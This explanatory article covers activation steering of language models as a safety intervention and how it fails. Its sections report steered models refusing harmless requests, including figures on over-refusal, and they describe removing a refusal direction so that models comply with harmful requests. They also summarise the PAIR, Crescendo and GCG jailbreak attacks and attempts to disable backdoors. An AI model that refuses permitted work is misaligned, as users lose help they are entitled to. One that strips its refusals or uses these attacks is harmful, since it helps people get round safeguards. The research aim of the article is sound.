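# Activation steering as a safety intervention: how it fails and how the failures are measured

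## How activation steering works and what it holds fixed

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. It leaves the model's weights, the parameters set by training, unchanged. Researchers have used steering to make models more or less sycophantic, to alter how often they refuse requests, and to make one model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. As a safety measure, they mostly use it to make models refuse harmful requests more often. But steered models sometimes repeat a phrase endlessly, refuse harmless questions or get worse at arithmetic. Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters.

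### Where the edit happens

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of (usually) some thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer makes two additions to a token's vector. An attention step gathers information from that token and the ones before it. Then a small neural network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on the token's vector alone. For the token at position i:

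x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Steering alters the residual stream at an intermediate layer, and every later layer computes from the altered vector. It also affects later tokens, because each token the model writes becomes part of its next input. If steering changes an opening "Sure" to "I cannot", for example, the new opening influences the rest of the answer.

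In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how a steering vector takes effect inside a model when the target behavior is refusal. Attention has one part that determines which earlier tokens to draw on and another that determines what to take from them. When they froze the first part at its unsteered values in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. So the vector mostly changes what attention takes from earlier tokens rather than which tokens it draws on.

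MLP neurons in the unedited model do something similar. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that each neuron adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron fires, and they describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Basic activation steering has no such gate and adds its vector regardless of context.

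### Addition, removal and clamping

Write h for an activation, v for the steering vector, and v̂ for the same direction scaled to length 1. The number v̂ · h, the projection, measures how far h extends along that direction. The three basic edits are:

- Addition: h′ = h + αv
- Removal: h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂
- Clamping: h′ = h − (v̂ · h)v̂ + cv̂

Here α is the steering strength and c is a constant. Addition shifts h by the same amount for every input. Clamping sets the projection of h onto v to c, whatever its original value, and removal is clamping with c = 0. All three leave the part of h orthogonal to v unchanged.

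For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, the first of which tracks refusal, and let v = (1, 0). A harmful request produces (4, 1) and a harmless one produces (1, 3).

| Edit | Harmful request | Harmless request | Gap along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 1) | (1, 3) | 3 |
| Addition, α = 3 | (7, 1) | (4, 3) | 3 |
| Removal | (0, 1) | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Clamping, c = 6 | (6, 1) | (6, 3) | 0 |

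After addition, the two requests are still 3 apart along v, so later layers can still distinguish them in that direction. But if the model refuses whenever the first number exceeds 3.5, it now refuses both. After clamping, only the second number distinguishes them. The clamp also moves the harmless request by 5 and the harmful one by only 2, so it changes the request that needed no correction more. With the same refusal threshold, a clamp at 3 would have lowered the harmful request's first number from 4 to 3, and the model would have answered it.

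Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, found the same contrast in Llama 3 8B Instruct, although real models do not apply a threshold to one number. They tested a request for a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and a request for career advice. With addition at α = 0, which is no steering, the model refused the botnet request and answered the career question. At α = 1 it refused both. Their own method fixes the projection before adding a multiple of v, and with it the model answered both requests at 0 and refused both at 1. The setting alone decided the outcome in this example, though control was imperfect across many prompts. They note that letting the setting decide regardless of the request is desirable only for someone who wants total control of the behaviour. An operator who wants the model to answer the career question and refuse the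 botnet request needs it to keep the difference between them, which clamping the projection removes.

The same work shows that removal assumes zero is a neutral value, although typical activations often lie far from zero. In the toy case, harmless requests sit near 1, so removal sets every projection to a value that no ordinary input produces. Marshall and colleagues therefore set the projection to its average on examples without the behaviour, and steer from there. In one recurrent model from the RWKV family, plain removal produced strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

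### Building a vector from contrasting examples

The usual way to compute v is to take the average activation on examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average on examples that do not. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) named one version of this method contrastive activation addition (CAA) in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*.

CAA starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers. One question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. To build a vector for accepting correction, the researcher makes two copies of the prompt, one ending in the letter that accepts the change and the other in the letter that declines it. The model reads both copies, and the researcher records the activation at the answer letter in a chosen layer. With D for the set of questions, p for a question,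 c₊ and c₋ for the two answer letters, and a for the recorded activation:

v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)]

The two copies differ only in their last letter, so most of the question's contribution cancels out. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces the remaining noise. During generation, the researcher adds v, scaled by a multiplier, at every token position after the user's prompt.

Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat. With the refusal vector at layer 13 of the larger model, the average probability of the refusing answer on 50 held-out questions was 0.56 at a multiplier of −1, 0.78 without steering and 0.86 at +1. But the corresponding scores for sycophancy were 0.56, 0.63 and 0.60, so adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score slightly. Larger multipliers degraded free-form answers, so the team restricted the range.

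### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues computed the field's best-known steering vector the same way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They studied 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the mean activation over 128 harmless instructions from the mean over 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each position in the template text between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these candidates, they kept the vector that best induced refusal when added and best prevented it when removed, while otherwise changing the model little.

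Adding this vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list three physical benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction at every layer made the models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. Later work found that refusal involves more than one dimension. *Minionese* (2026) reviews evidence for families of refusal directions and for a separate direction that tracks harmfulness, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for different categories of refusal.

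### Finding and clamping a feature

A difference of means requires someone to decide in advance which behaviour to contrast. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations, without labels. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. An encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values, and a decoder rebuilds h from that list:

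fᵢ(h) = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = b + Σ fᵢ(h)dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and dᵢ is the direction belonging to feature i. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large feature values, so most feature values are zero. The dictionaries held about 1, 4 and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Many features correspond to recognisable concepts. The reconstruction captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and the error term, h − ĥ, is what it missed.

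To clamp a feature, the researcher encodes the activation, overwrites one entry of the list with a constant c, decodes the edited list and adds the error term back. Because the decoder is linear, everything except feature i cancels, and the whole procedure reduces to

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

When the feature is inactive, as most features are on most tokens, clamping it to c is the same as adding dᵢ with strength c. When the feature is already active, clamping adds only enough to bring it up to c. Clamping therefore gives all inputs the same value for that feature, but their projections onto dᵢ can still differ because other features and the error term can also have components along dᵢ.

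O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) showed in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* that finding a feature for refusal can take little searching. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the output of the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail and found fewer than 100 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. A feature can be active during refusals without causing them, so it matters that they also tested candidates by clamping them to 12 and counting refusals on a sample of 250 prompts. Feature 22373 had the strongest and most consistent effect, but clamping it also lowered the model's accuracy on unrelated questions.

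Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet at every token of every input. They usually had to set a feature outside its range on ordinary text to get interesting results. They suspect this is because related features normally rise together, while a clamp raises only one. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature at 10 times its maximum led the model to identify itself as the bridge. Clamping a feature at around 100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

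### The choices that a practitioner makes

Anyone applying steering must choose the layer, the strength, the token positions, and when to apply the edit at all. Published work differs on the first three.

| Work | Model | Layer | Strength | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 7B Chat | 13 | Multipliers such as ±1 and ±2 | After the prompt |
| Arditi and colleagues, addition | 13 chat models | The vector's source layer | The mean difference, once | All |
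| Arditi and colleagues, removal | 13 chat models | Every layer | Projection set to 0 | All |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | Typically −10 to 10 times the feature's maximum | All |

The choice of layer strongly affects how well steering works. Marshall and colleagues got the best results near the middle of the network and found that a poor choice of layer produced either no effect or nonsense. O'Brien and colleagues chose the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini because their autoencoder reached a far lower training loss there than at other layers.

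Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers because they are measured differently. A CAA multiplier scales a raw mean difference, O'Brien and colleagues' 12 is a feature value, and Templeton and colleagues use multiples of a feature's maximum. Changing the strength can also change which task a vector steers towards. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, so a test at one strength is weak evidence about another. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer well for their own task but, when summed, steer for an unrelated one.

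The choice of token positions determines whether the edit also affects how the model processes the request. CAA edits only the tokens after the prompt, while Arditi and colleagues edit the prompt tokens as well. Every method in the table applies its edit to all inputs, harmful or not. Conditional steering adds a detector and applies the edit only when it is triggered.

### Why safety researchers use it, and whether products do

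Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering usually takes less data than fine-tuning, leaves the parameters unchanged and adds little computation at run time, although its effect varies from one input to the next. Panickssery and colleagues built a CAA vector in under five minutes on one GPU, whereas fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. An operator can also restore the original model by no longer applying the vector, which makes steering tempting as a quick fix for a model already in use.

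There is little evidence that activation steering has been used in products. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes a research demonstration in 2024, when a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up was online for 24 hours. The closest case to a safeguard appears in the system card of Claude Fable 5, which Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* dates to 9 June 2026. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic wrote that it would limit the model's help with building frontier language models "through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning", without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that within 48 hours Anthropic had switched to openly passing such requests to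 a weaker model. Because the passage lists steering vectors only as an example, it is unclear whether the product ever used one. The measure was also aimed at people developing competing models, while most steering research concerns harmful requests.

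## Safety gained and accuracy lost with one refusal feature held on

O'Brien and colleagues ran an early and unusually full test of steering as a safeguard, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025. They held a single SAE feature, number 22373, at a high value in Phi-3 Mini while the model responded to prompts ranging from requests for malware to school arithmetic. The model refused many more harmful requests, but it also refused most of the harmless requests in one test set and got nearly two thirds of the arithmetic wrong. Much of the later work on steering tries to increase refusals of harmful requests without causing the other two problems.

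### From one refusal to one feature

The team identified 52 candidate features from Phi-3 Mini's refusal to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and used a classifier to count refusals on the 250 test prompts from WildGuard, a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests.

Most of the 52 features had little to do with refusing. Clamping 39 of them left refusals of harmful prompts at or below the unsteered rate of 57.5%, and only five raised the rate by more than ten points. Feature 22373 raised it the most, to 97%, but also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 5.8% to 65%. Feature 20528 came second, with refusal rates of 84% for harmful prompts and 18% for harmless ones. The gap between the two rates, a rough measure of how well the model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, was 52 points without steering, 67 with feature 20528 and only 32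 with feature 22373. The team chose feature 22373, favouring a higher refusal rate over a better separation of harmful and harmless requests.

The 250 prompts come from the same WildGuard test set later used for the main results, which may make the WildGuard figures look slightly too good. The team also tested the two leading features on the other single-turn benchmarks before selecting feature 22373 for the main experiments.

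In preliminary runs with different clamp values, the model's answers mostly began to change only above 10. The clamp was also tested against PAIR, an automated attack in which a second language model writes a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training), receives a judge's verdict on the result and rewrites the prompt. PAIR's success rate fell sharply as the clamp rose, from 91.4% without steering to 86.9% at a clamp of 4, 70.3% at 8, 41.1% at 10 and 10.0% at 12. Refusals of harmless prompts also rose with the clamp, and accuracy dropped quickly at the higher values. O'Brien and colleagues settled on 10 as a balanced setting and 12 for operators who put safety first.

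### Results on Phi-3 Mini

The main evaluation measured accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, two benchmarks used often in steering research. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with four options per question. GSM8K is a set of grade-school math word problems that the model solves step by step in writing.

| Phi-3 Mini | No steering | Clamp 10 | Clamp 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, harmful prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
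| WildGuard, harmless prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful prompts by about five points. It also increased refusals of harmless prompts by 28 points and lowered accuracy by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. On XSTest, which mixes unsafe questions with safe ones that sound alarming ("How can I kill a Python process?"), the unsteered model already refused 90.5% of the unsafe questions, so steering had little room to improve on that. Refusals of the safe questions still rose from 21.6% to 45.6% at clamp 12.

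Clamping the less aggressive feature, 20528, to 12 gave a better balance in some respects. The model refused 79.1% of harmful WildGuard prompts and 19.5% of harmless ones, and its GSM8K accuracy fell only to 76.9%, but its MMLU accuracy still fell to 57.5%. Clamping both features to 12 was worse than clamping either alone. The model then refused 90.3% of harmless prompts, and its accuracy dropped to 26.0% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and to 8.3% on GSM8K.

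Steering also helped in longer conversations. In the Crescendo attack, GPT-4o opens with innocent questions, such as the history of the Molotov cocktail, and works towards a harmful request over at most ten turns. If the model resists, GPT-4o backtracks and tries another approach. The team ran 90 to 110 conversations on each of five topics and counted an attack as successful if the model gave the harmful content at least once. The average success rate fell from 55.9% to 42.7% at clamp 10 and 32.6% at clamp 12. At clamp 12, the rate fell from 79.8% to 40.4% for malware, but only from 21.9% to 17.2% for vaccine misinformation.

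Low clamp values were also enough against GCG, an attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request, optimised to make the model start its reply with "Sure". Holding features 22373 and 20528 at 4 cut the success rate of strings optimised on Phi-3 Mini from 53.8% to 13.0%. MMLU fell by only three points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the strings work by suppressing refusal, which clamping the refusal features prevents. However, they optimised the strings against the unsteered model, and an attacker who could optimise against the steered model might do much better.

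### A safety prompt and attention steering

The simplest alternative to steering is a system prompt, a standing instruction that the operator places before the conversation. This study used one that instructed Phi-3 Mini to be responsible and to refuse further interaction with users who kept rephrasing a request. With that prompt and no steering, the model refused 69.5% of WildGuard's harmful prompts and 18.1% of its harmless ones. Its accuracy barely changed, at 68.0% on MMLU and 83.5% on GSM8K. However, it refused 55.2% of the safe questions in XSTest, more than it did at clamp 12.

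The Crescendo results are too inconsistent to rank the prompt and the two clamps on multi-turn attacks. In one run, the prompt had an average attack success rate of 29.4%, lower than either clamp's. A second run of what seems to be the same set-up gave 71.2%, even though the refusal rates for harmful prompts on WildGuard and XSTest were identical in both runs. This 42-point difference is larger than the 23 points by which the clamp at 12 lowered the success rate. O'Brien and colleagues see the discrepancy as a sign of how hard it is to rely on a language model as judge.

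The team also tried attention steering, which makes selected attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention step) give more weight to a highlighted passage, in this case the safety prompt. With 64 heads steered, the model refused 91.6% of harmful and 56.4% of harmless WildGuard prompts, and scored 56.3% on MMLU and 69.1% on GSM8K. This was about as safe as the clamp at 10 and reduced accuracy about as much, but it led the model to refuse more harmless prompts. Its Crescendo rate of 67.7% is a small improvement on the second baseline of 71.2%, which is the right comparison because both come from the same series of runs.

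### Why the wrong answers were not refusals

The steered model lost accuracy because it answered exam questions incorrectly rather than refusing them. O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in all the accuracy benchmarks and found none. On MMLU, the model picked option C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread about evenly across the four letters.

A model that always picked C would score about 25%, the same as guessing, so a strong preference for one letter pulls the score towards 25%. The fall at clamp 12 is proportionally larger when measured from that level instead of from zero. Phi-3 Mini scored 43.8 points above 25% without steering and 11.0 points above it at clamp 12, so it lost three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

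The losses did not follow sensitive subject matter either. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 27.0% in high school world history, from 89.3% to 41.0% in marketing and from 73% to 32% in high school computer science. Many of the subjects with small losses had low accuracy to begin with. College mathematics, for instance, fell from 35% to 30%.

A preference for certain answer letters can't explain the errors on GSM8K, because its problems aren't multiple choice. In one problem, a building has 15 floors with 8 units each, and three quarters of the units are occupied. The steered model answered that 270 units were empty, but the correct number is 30. The autoencoder itself caused little of the loss. When the team passed activations through it without clamping any features, accuracy was 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to the original model's.

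To test whether refusal features hurt accuracy more than other features do, O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment with feature 216, which pushes the model to talk about philosophy. Clamping it could lower benchmark accuracy even more than clamping the refusal feature did. It also produced some odd answers. When asked for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles, the model said they were created by "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". The team concluded that this way of steering lowers accuracy in general, not only when it is used for safety.

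A single control feature is weak evidence for so broad a conclusion, and this one, feature 216, was not fully separate from refusal. It came from the same Molotov cocktail refusal, and in the initial search it raised measured refusals of harmless prompts from about 6% to 30% and lowered those of harmful prompts from about 58% to 34%. Some of that change may be classifier error, since a digression on Kant in reply to a practical question can look like a refusal. Still, the control shows that refusal features are not the only ones that damage accuracy.

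The team also tried multiplying the refusal feature's existing value instead of holding it constant, hoping to strengthen it only where the model already had some reason to refuse. Multiplying by 100 left MMLU at 67.7% but raised refusals of safe XSTest questions from 21.6% to 32.8%. Multiplying by 500 reduced MMLU to 1.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers. Multiplying a value of zero has no effect, so the feature must have been active at low levels on ordinary exam questions.

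It is still unclear why holding a refusal feature on makes a model choose the wrong letter, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes one possible mechanism in another model. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-option test. When the researchers added a statement that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, with the model choosing the wrong letter rather than refusing. They traced this to a refusal feature that interacts with harm-detection features and keeps attention away from the correct option. Suppressing that feature alone raised accuracy back to 93%.

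Something similar could happen in Phi-3 Mini, but nobody has tested it there. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the effect depended on signs of harm in the prompt, and a marketing question has none. Anthropic also presents the finding as preliminary.

### The same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with a new autoencoder and new features. At a clamp of 2.5, their summary table gives 60.65% both for refusals of safe XSTest questions and for GSM8K accuracy. The full sweep in the appendix gives a refusal rate of 8.00%, the same as without steering, so the summary table's refusal figure is a misprint.

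The full sweep for the better of the two features, number 28305, runs as follows.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, clamp | WildGuard, harmful refused | WildGuard, harmless refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 3.1% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 1.5 | 72.8% | 6.9% | 65.6% | 81.4% |
| 2.5 | 80.0% | 11.9% | 59.1% | 60.7% |
| 3.0 | 82.2% | 16.2% | 53.1% | 7.1% |
| 4.0 | 84.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% | 0.4% |

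Llama distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better than Phi-3 Mini did. With the feature clamped at 1.5, refusals of harmful prompts rose by 13 points, while accuracy fell by about 2 points on MMLU and did not fall on GSM8K. But the safe range is narrow. Raising the clamp from 2.5 to 3.0 increased refusals of harmful prompts by 2 points and nearly eliminated the model's ability to solve word problems. The clamp values can't be compared with those for Phi-3 Mini because each autoencoder has its own scale.

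### What the refusal rates would mean in use

A benchmark reports separate rates for harmful and harmless prompts, while a service receives a mixture that is mostly harmless. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful, and that Phi-3 Mini refuses both kinds at its WildGuard rates. The additional refusals at clamp 12 would be:

- Harmful requests: 20 × (0.9602 − 0.5833) ≈ 7.5
- Harmless requests: 980 × (0.6836 − 0.0603) ≈ 611

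For each additional harmful request refused, the model would also refuse about 81 more harmless ones. At clamp 10, it would refuse about 6.5 more harmful requests and 339 more harmless ones. With the system prompt, the increases would be about 2.2 and 118. In both cases, that is a little over 50 additional harmless refusals for each additional harmful request refused. Without steering, about one in six refused requests would be harmful, compared with about one in 36 at clamp 12.

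At clamp 12, the additional refusals would be split evenly between harmful and harmless requests only if about 62% of all requests were harmful. An operator may still accept the trade if a single harmful answer could do enough damage, for example in a service that handles questions about pathogens. Alternatively, the operator could clamp the feature only when a classifier flags a request, which O'Brien and colleagues also tried.

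This calculation is an illustration rather than a forecast, because WildGuard's harmless prompts are harder than ordinary requests. Some imitate the elaborate role-play of real jailbreaks, such as one that asks the model to imagine being a marine biologist working for Greenpeace. A steered model would probably refuse requests for recipes or spreadsheet help less often.

### What accuracy tests can see

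For years, researchers have usually checked whether steering damages a model by giving it a multiple-choice exam. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first systematic attempts to do this. The researchers steered 29 features related to social bias and political ideology in Claude 3 Sonnet, at strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on MMLU and on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge. Accuracy held up fairly well for all 29 features between −5 and 5, a range they named the "sweet spot", and dropped sharply outside it.

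A model in the sweet spot could still have changed in ways that MMLU does not measure. Between −5 and 5, turning up a feature for awareness of gender bias raised the model's score for gender bias by 10% and its score for age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion shifted answers about immigration by 21.6%, more than a feature for immigration did (3.9%). But turning up two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories with little effect on accuracy. Anthropic acknowledged that fixed multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of what a model does.

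In the Llama sweep, at a clamp of 3.0, MMLU accuracy was still 53.1%, well above guessing, but GSM8K accuracy had fallen to 7.1%. Someone who checked only MMLU would have seen that the model was weaker, but not that it had almost lost the ability to solve word problems. The two benchmarks differ in subject as well as format, so format may not account for the whole gap.

The length of the answers is a likely reason. For MMLU, the model had to write only the word "answer" and a letter. For GSM8K, it wrote out its reasoning. Steering affects every token, and each faulty token becomes part of the input for the next. As a toy calculation, suppose steering gives each token an independent 1% chance of a ruinous error. An answer of three tokens then has a 97% chance of avoiding such an error, and an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance. Multiple choice also limits how far accuracy falls, because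 a model that has lost all its knowledge but still names a letter gets about a quarter of the questions right.

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) reports the same problem with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the input. Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by steering. A direction built from a set of six questions, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect such models, worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor would not normally know the trigger. No single push switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking at least one of them. The paper also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers, so an operator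 who approves a steered model on its MMLU score could release one that writes badly.

One remedy is to make the model reason in writing and then grade both the text and the final answer. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues did this with 171 MMLU questions in *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026). They used Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire that selects SAE features from a plain description of the desired behaviour. The 14 behaviours were mostly stylistic, such as being humorous or concise, and did not include refusal. GPT-4o-mini rated the coherence of each response from 1 to 5.

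| Model and method | Accuracy | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no change | 64.1% | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt | 66.2% | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 46.3% | 2.24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no change | 85.5% | 4.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompt | 86.9% | 4.95 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 73.4% | 3.89 |

Asking for the behaviour in the prompt did not worsen either measure. Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, scoring 3.34 out of 5 against 2.98 in the 8B model. Its effect on accuracy varied widely with the behaviour. Steering the 8B model to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational cut accuracy to 24.7%.

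Part of the accuracy loss came from responses that gave no answer. Sprejer and colleagues marked a response wrong if it lacked a valid answer tag, and incoherent responses often did. Responses with coherence near 1 were right only 30 to 35% of the time, compared with 70 to 90% for those rated 5. They tested only the tool's default strength, so a weaker setting might have reduced accuracy less. They also had the model write out its reasoning every time, so their results don't show how much of the loss would have been missed if the model had answered with only a letter. *Mind the coherence gap*, a small pilot whose experiments date from January 2025, used the same tool on open-ended requests such as stories and personal advice. Steering lowered coherence by about 0.6 points, and prompting did not lower it.

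Perplexity offers a way to measure written text without a judge. For a text of n tokens t₁, …, tₙ, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(tₖ | t₁, …, tₖ₋₁))

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. A higher value means that the text is more surprising to the model. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, applied this to CAA vectors in Llama 3 8B for personality traits, political bias and safety-related behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. They collected the unsteered model's own answers to a set of questions and measured how surprising those answers became once they steered the model. Even at a strength of 1, perplexity worsened on almost every topic.

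That is evidence of a broad effect, but not all of it is damage. A vector that makes a model more honest should make its old, less honest answers less likely, and that success counts as a loss on this measure. A smaller experiment shows both the intended change and the damage. When Hao and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B with a feature for French, French text became the most predictable and Dutch text the least.

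The team also compared model sizes. On 540 questions meant to resemble real use, a judge's coherence ratings fell much faster in Llama 3 8B than in Llama 3 70B as steering strength increased. The vectors made no obvious difference to the intended behaviours on those questions, so coherence fell without any obvious benefit. The team concluded from ratings like these that larger models resist damage from steering better.

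Their own MMLU results show the opposite, with the larger model doing worse relative to its baseline. At a strength of 2, with vectors built from 89 examples, the 8B model scored 3.7% above its unsteered baseline and the 70B model 8.4% below. Vectors built from a single example lowered the 8B model's score by 30.7% and the 70B model's by 60.0%. In the tests by Sprejer and colleagues, however, the larger model lost less accuracy and less coherence.

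A strength of 2 may not push both models equally hard, because the steering vectors and the activations they modify differ in length between the models. A fair comparison would scale the push to the size of each model's activations. Hao and colleagues leave the best ratio of push to activation size for future work.

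## Repetition loops and cut-off text

At a high enough strength, steering stops a model from producing usable text. Researchers call this collapse, and it takes two main forms. In repetition collapse, the model keeps repeating a word, phrase or sentence. In truncation collapse, it stops mid-sentence or before writing anything. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering*, an ICML 2026 study, sorts the failures of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into these two types and defines a numerical test for each.

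A model normally ends its answer by producing a special end token. Operators also cap the number of tokens in case it doesn't. In truncation collapse, the model produces the end token too early. A looping model often fails to produce it and continues until it reaches the cap. Both kinds of answer can break off mid-sentence, so a researcher has to check whether the end token or the cap stopped the text.

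Unsteered models sometimes loop too. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) describes models that keep numbering list entries while giving the same answer in each one. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation*, describe failures ranging from explicit looping to a gradual loss of variety. A steered model's collapse rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for the same model unsteered.

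### How a loop can form

Many steering methods push activations in the same direction at every token, which favours the same kinds of continuation each time. To see how strong this effect can be, let z_w be the score that a model gives to token w before it picks the next one. It converts the scores into probabilities:

p_w = exp(z_w) / Σ exp(z_u)

Suppose that steering with strength α adds αb_w to the score of token w, with the same b_w at every position. The odds of choosing w over another token u then change by the same factor every time:

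exp(α(b_w − b_u))

If b_w − b_u = 1, the factor is about 2.7 at a strength of 1 and about 55 at a strength of 4. Real steering is less regular, because later layers respond to the context as well as to the steering. Still, the formula shows how a moderate increase in strength could turn a mild preference into near certainty.

Language models tend to continue patterns, so once a phrase that the steering favours has appeared twice, it is more likely to appear a third time. Each new copy strengthens the pattern in the context, and the steering keeps pushing the model towards the same phrase.

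A toy calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that after k copies of a sentence, an unsteered model writes another copy with probability 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 50% after one copy, 75% after two and 88% after three. Multiplying these probabilities for every k gives about a 29% chance that the model never stops. If steering triples the odds of another copy each time, that chance rises to about 62%. If the probability stayed at 50% after every copy, every loop would eventually end.

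Looping also depends on how the model picks tokens. Many steering experiments use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely token. Once a repeated token's probability passes 50%, the model is certain to choose it, so a small increase in steering strength that moves the probability from 49% to 51% could turn a normal answer into a loop.

### Evidence for the steps

The words repeated in the loops are some evidence that steering itself helps to start the loops. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as the models summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. The quality of the summaries fell substantially at steering strengths beyond about 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that fitted the steering, such as good news when steered towards positive sentiment. At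 higher strengths, they repeated words closely related to the steering direction. Steering towards toxicity often produced loops of toxic keywords instead of a summary.

Other experiments varied the number of tokens steered. The ICML study found that steering only the early tokens of an answer reduced collapse and still changed the behaviour. This fits the idea that repeated steering causes much of the damage, while the opening of an answer shapes what follows. *COLD-Steer* (2026) steers only the prompt tokens, to limit compounding. In Llama 2 7B Chat, also steering every generated token did not reliably improve the results and often made them worse.

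*Right Token, Right Time* (2026) reports results for steering Llama 3.1 8B at different shares of the tokens, using a vector meant to reduce toxicity and ordinary instructions as prompts. In the table, rep-3 is the share of three-word sequences that repeat an earlier one, and distinct-2 is the share of two-word sequences that are different from each other.

| Share of tokens steered | Perplexity | rep-3 | distinct-2 |
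|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 27.2 | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 33.5 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 44.1 | 0.11 | 0.66 |
| All | 48.6 | 0.12 | 0.62 |

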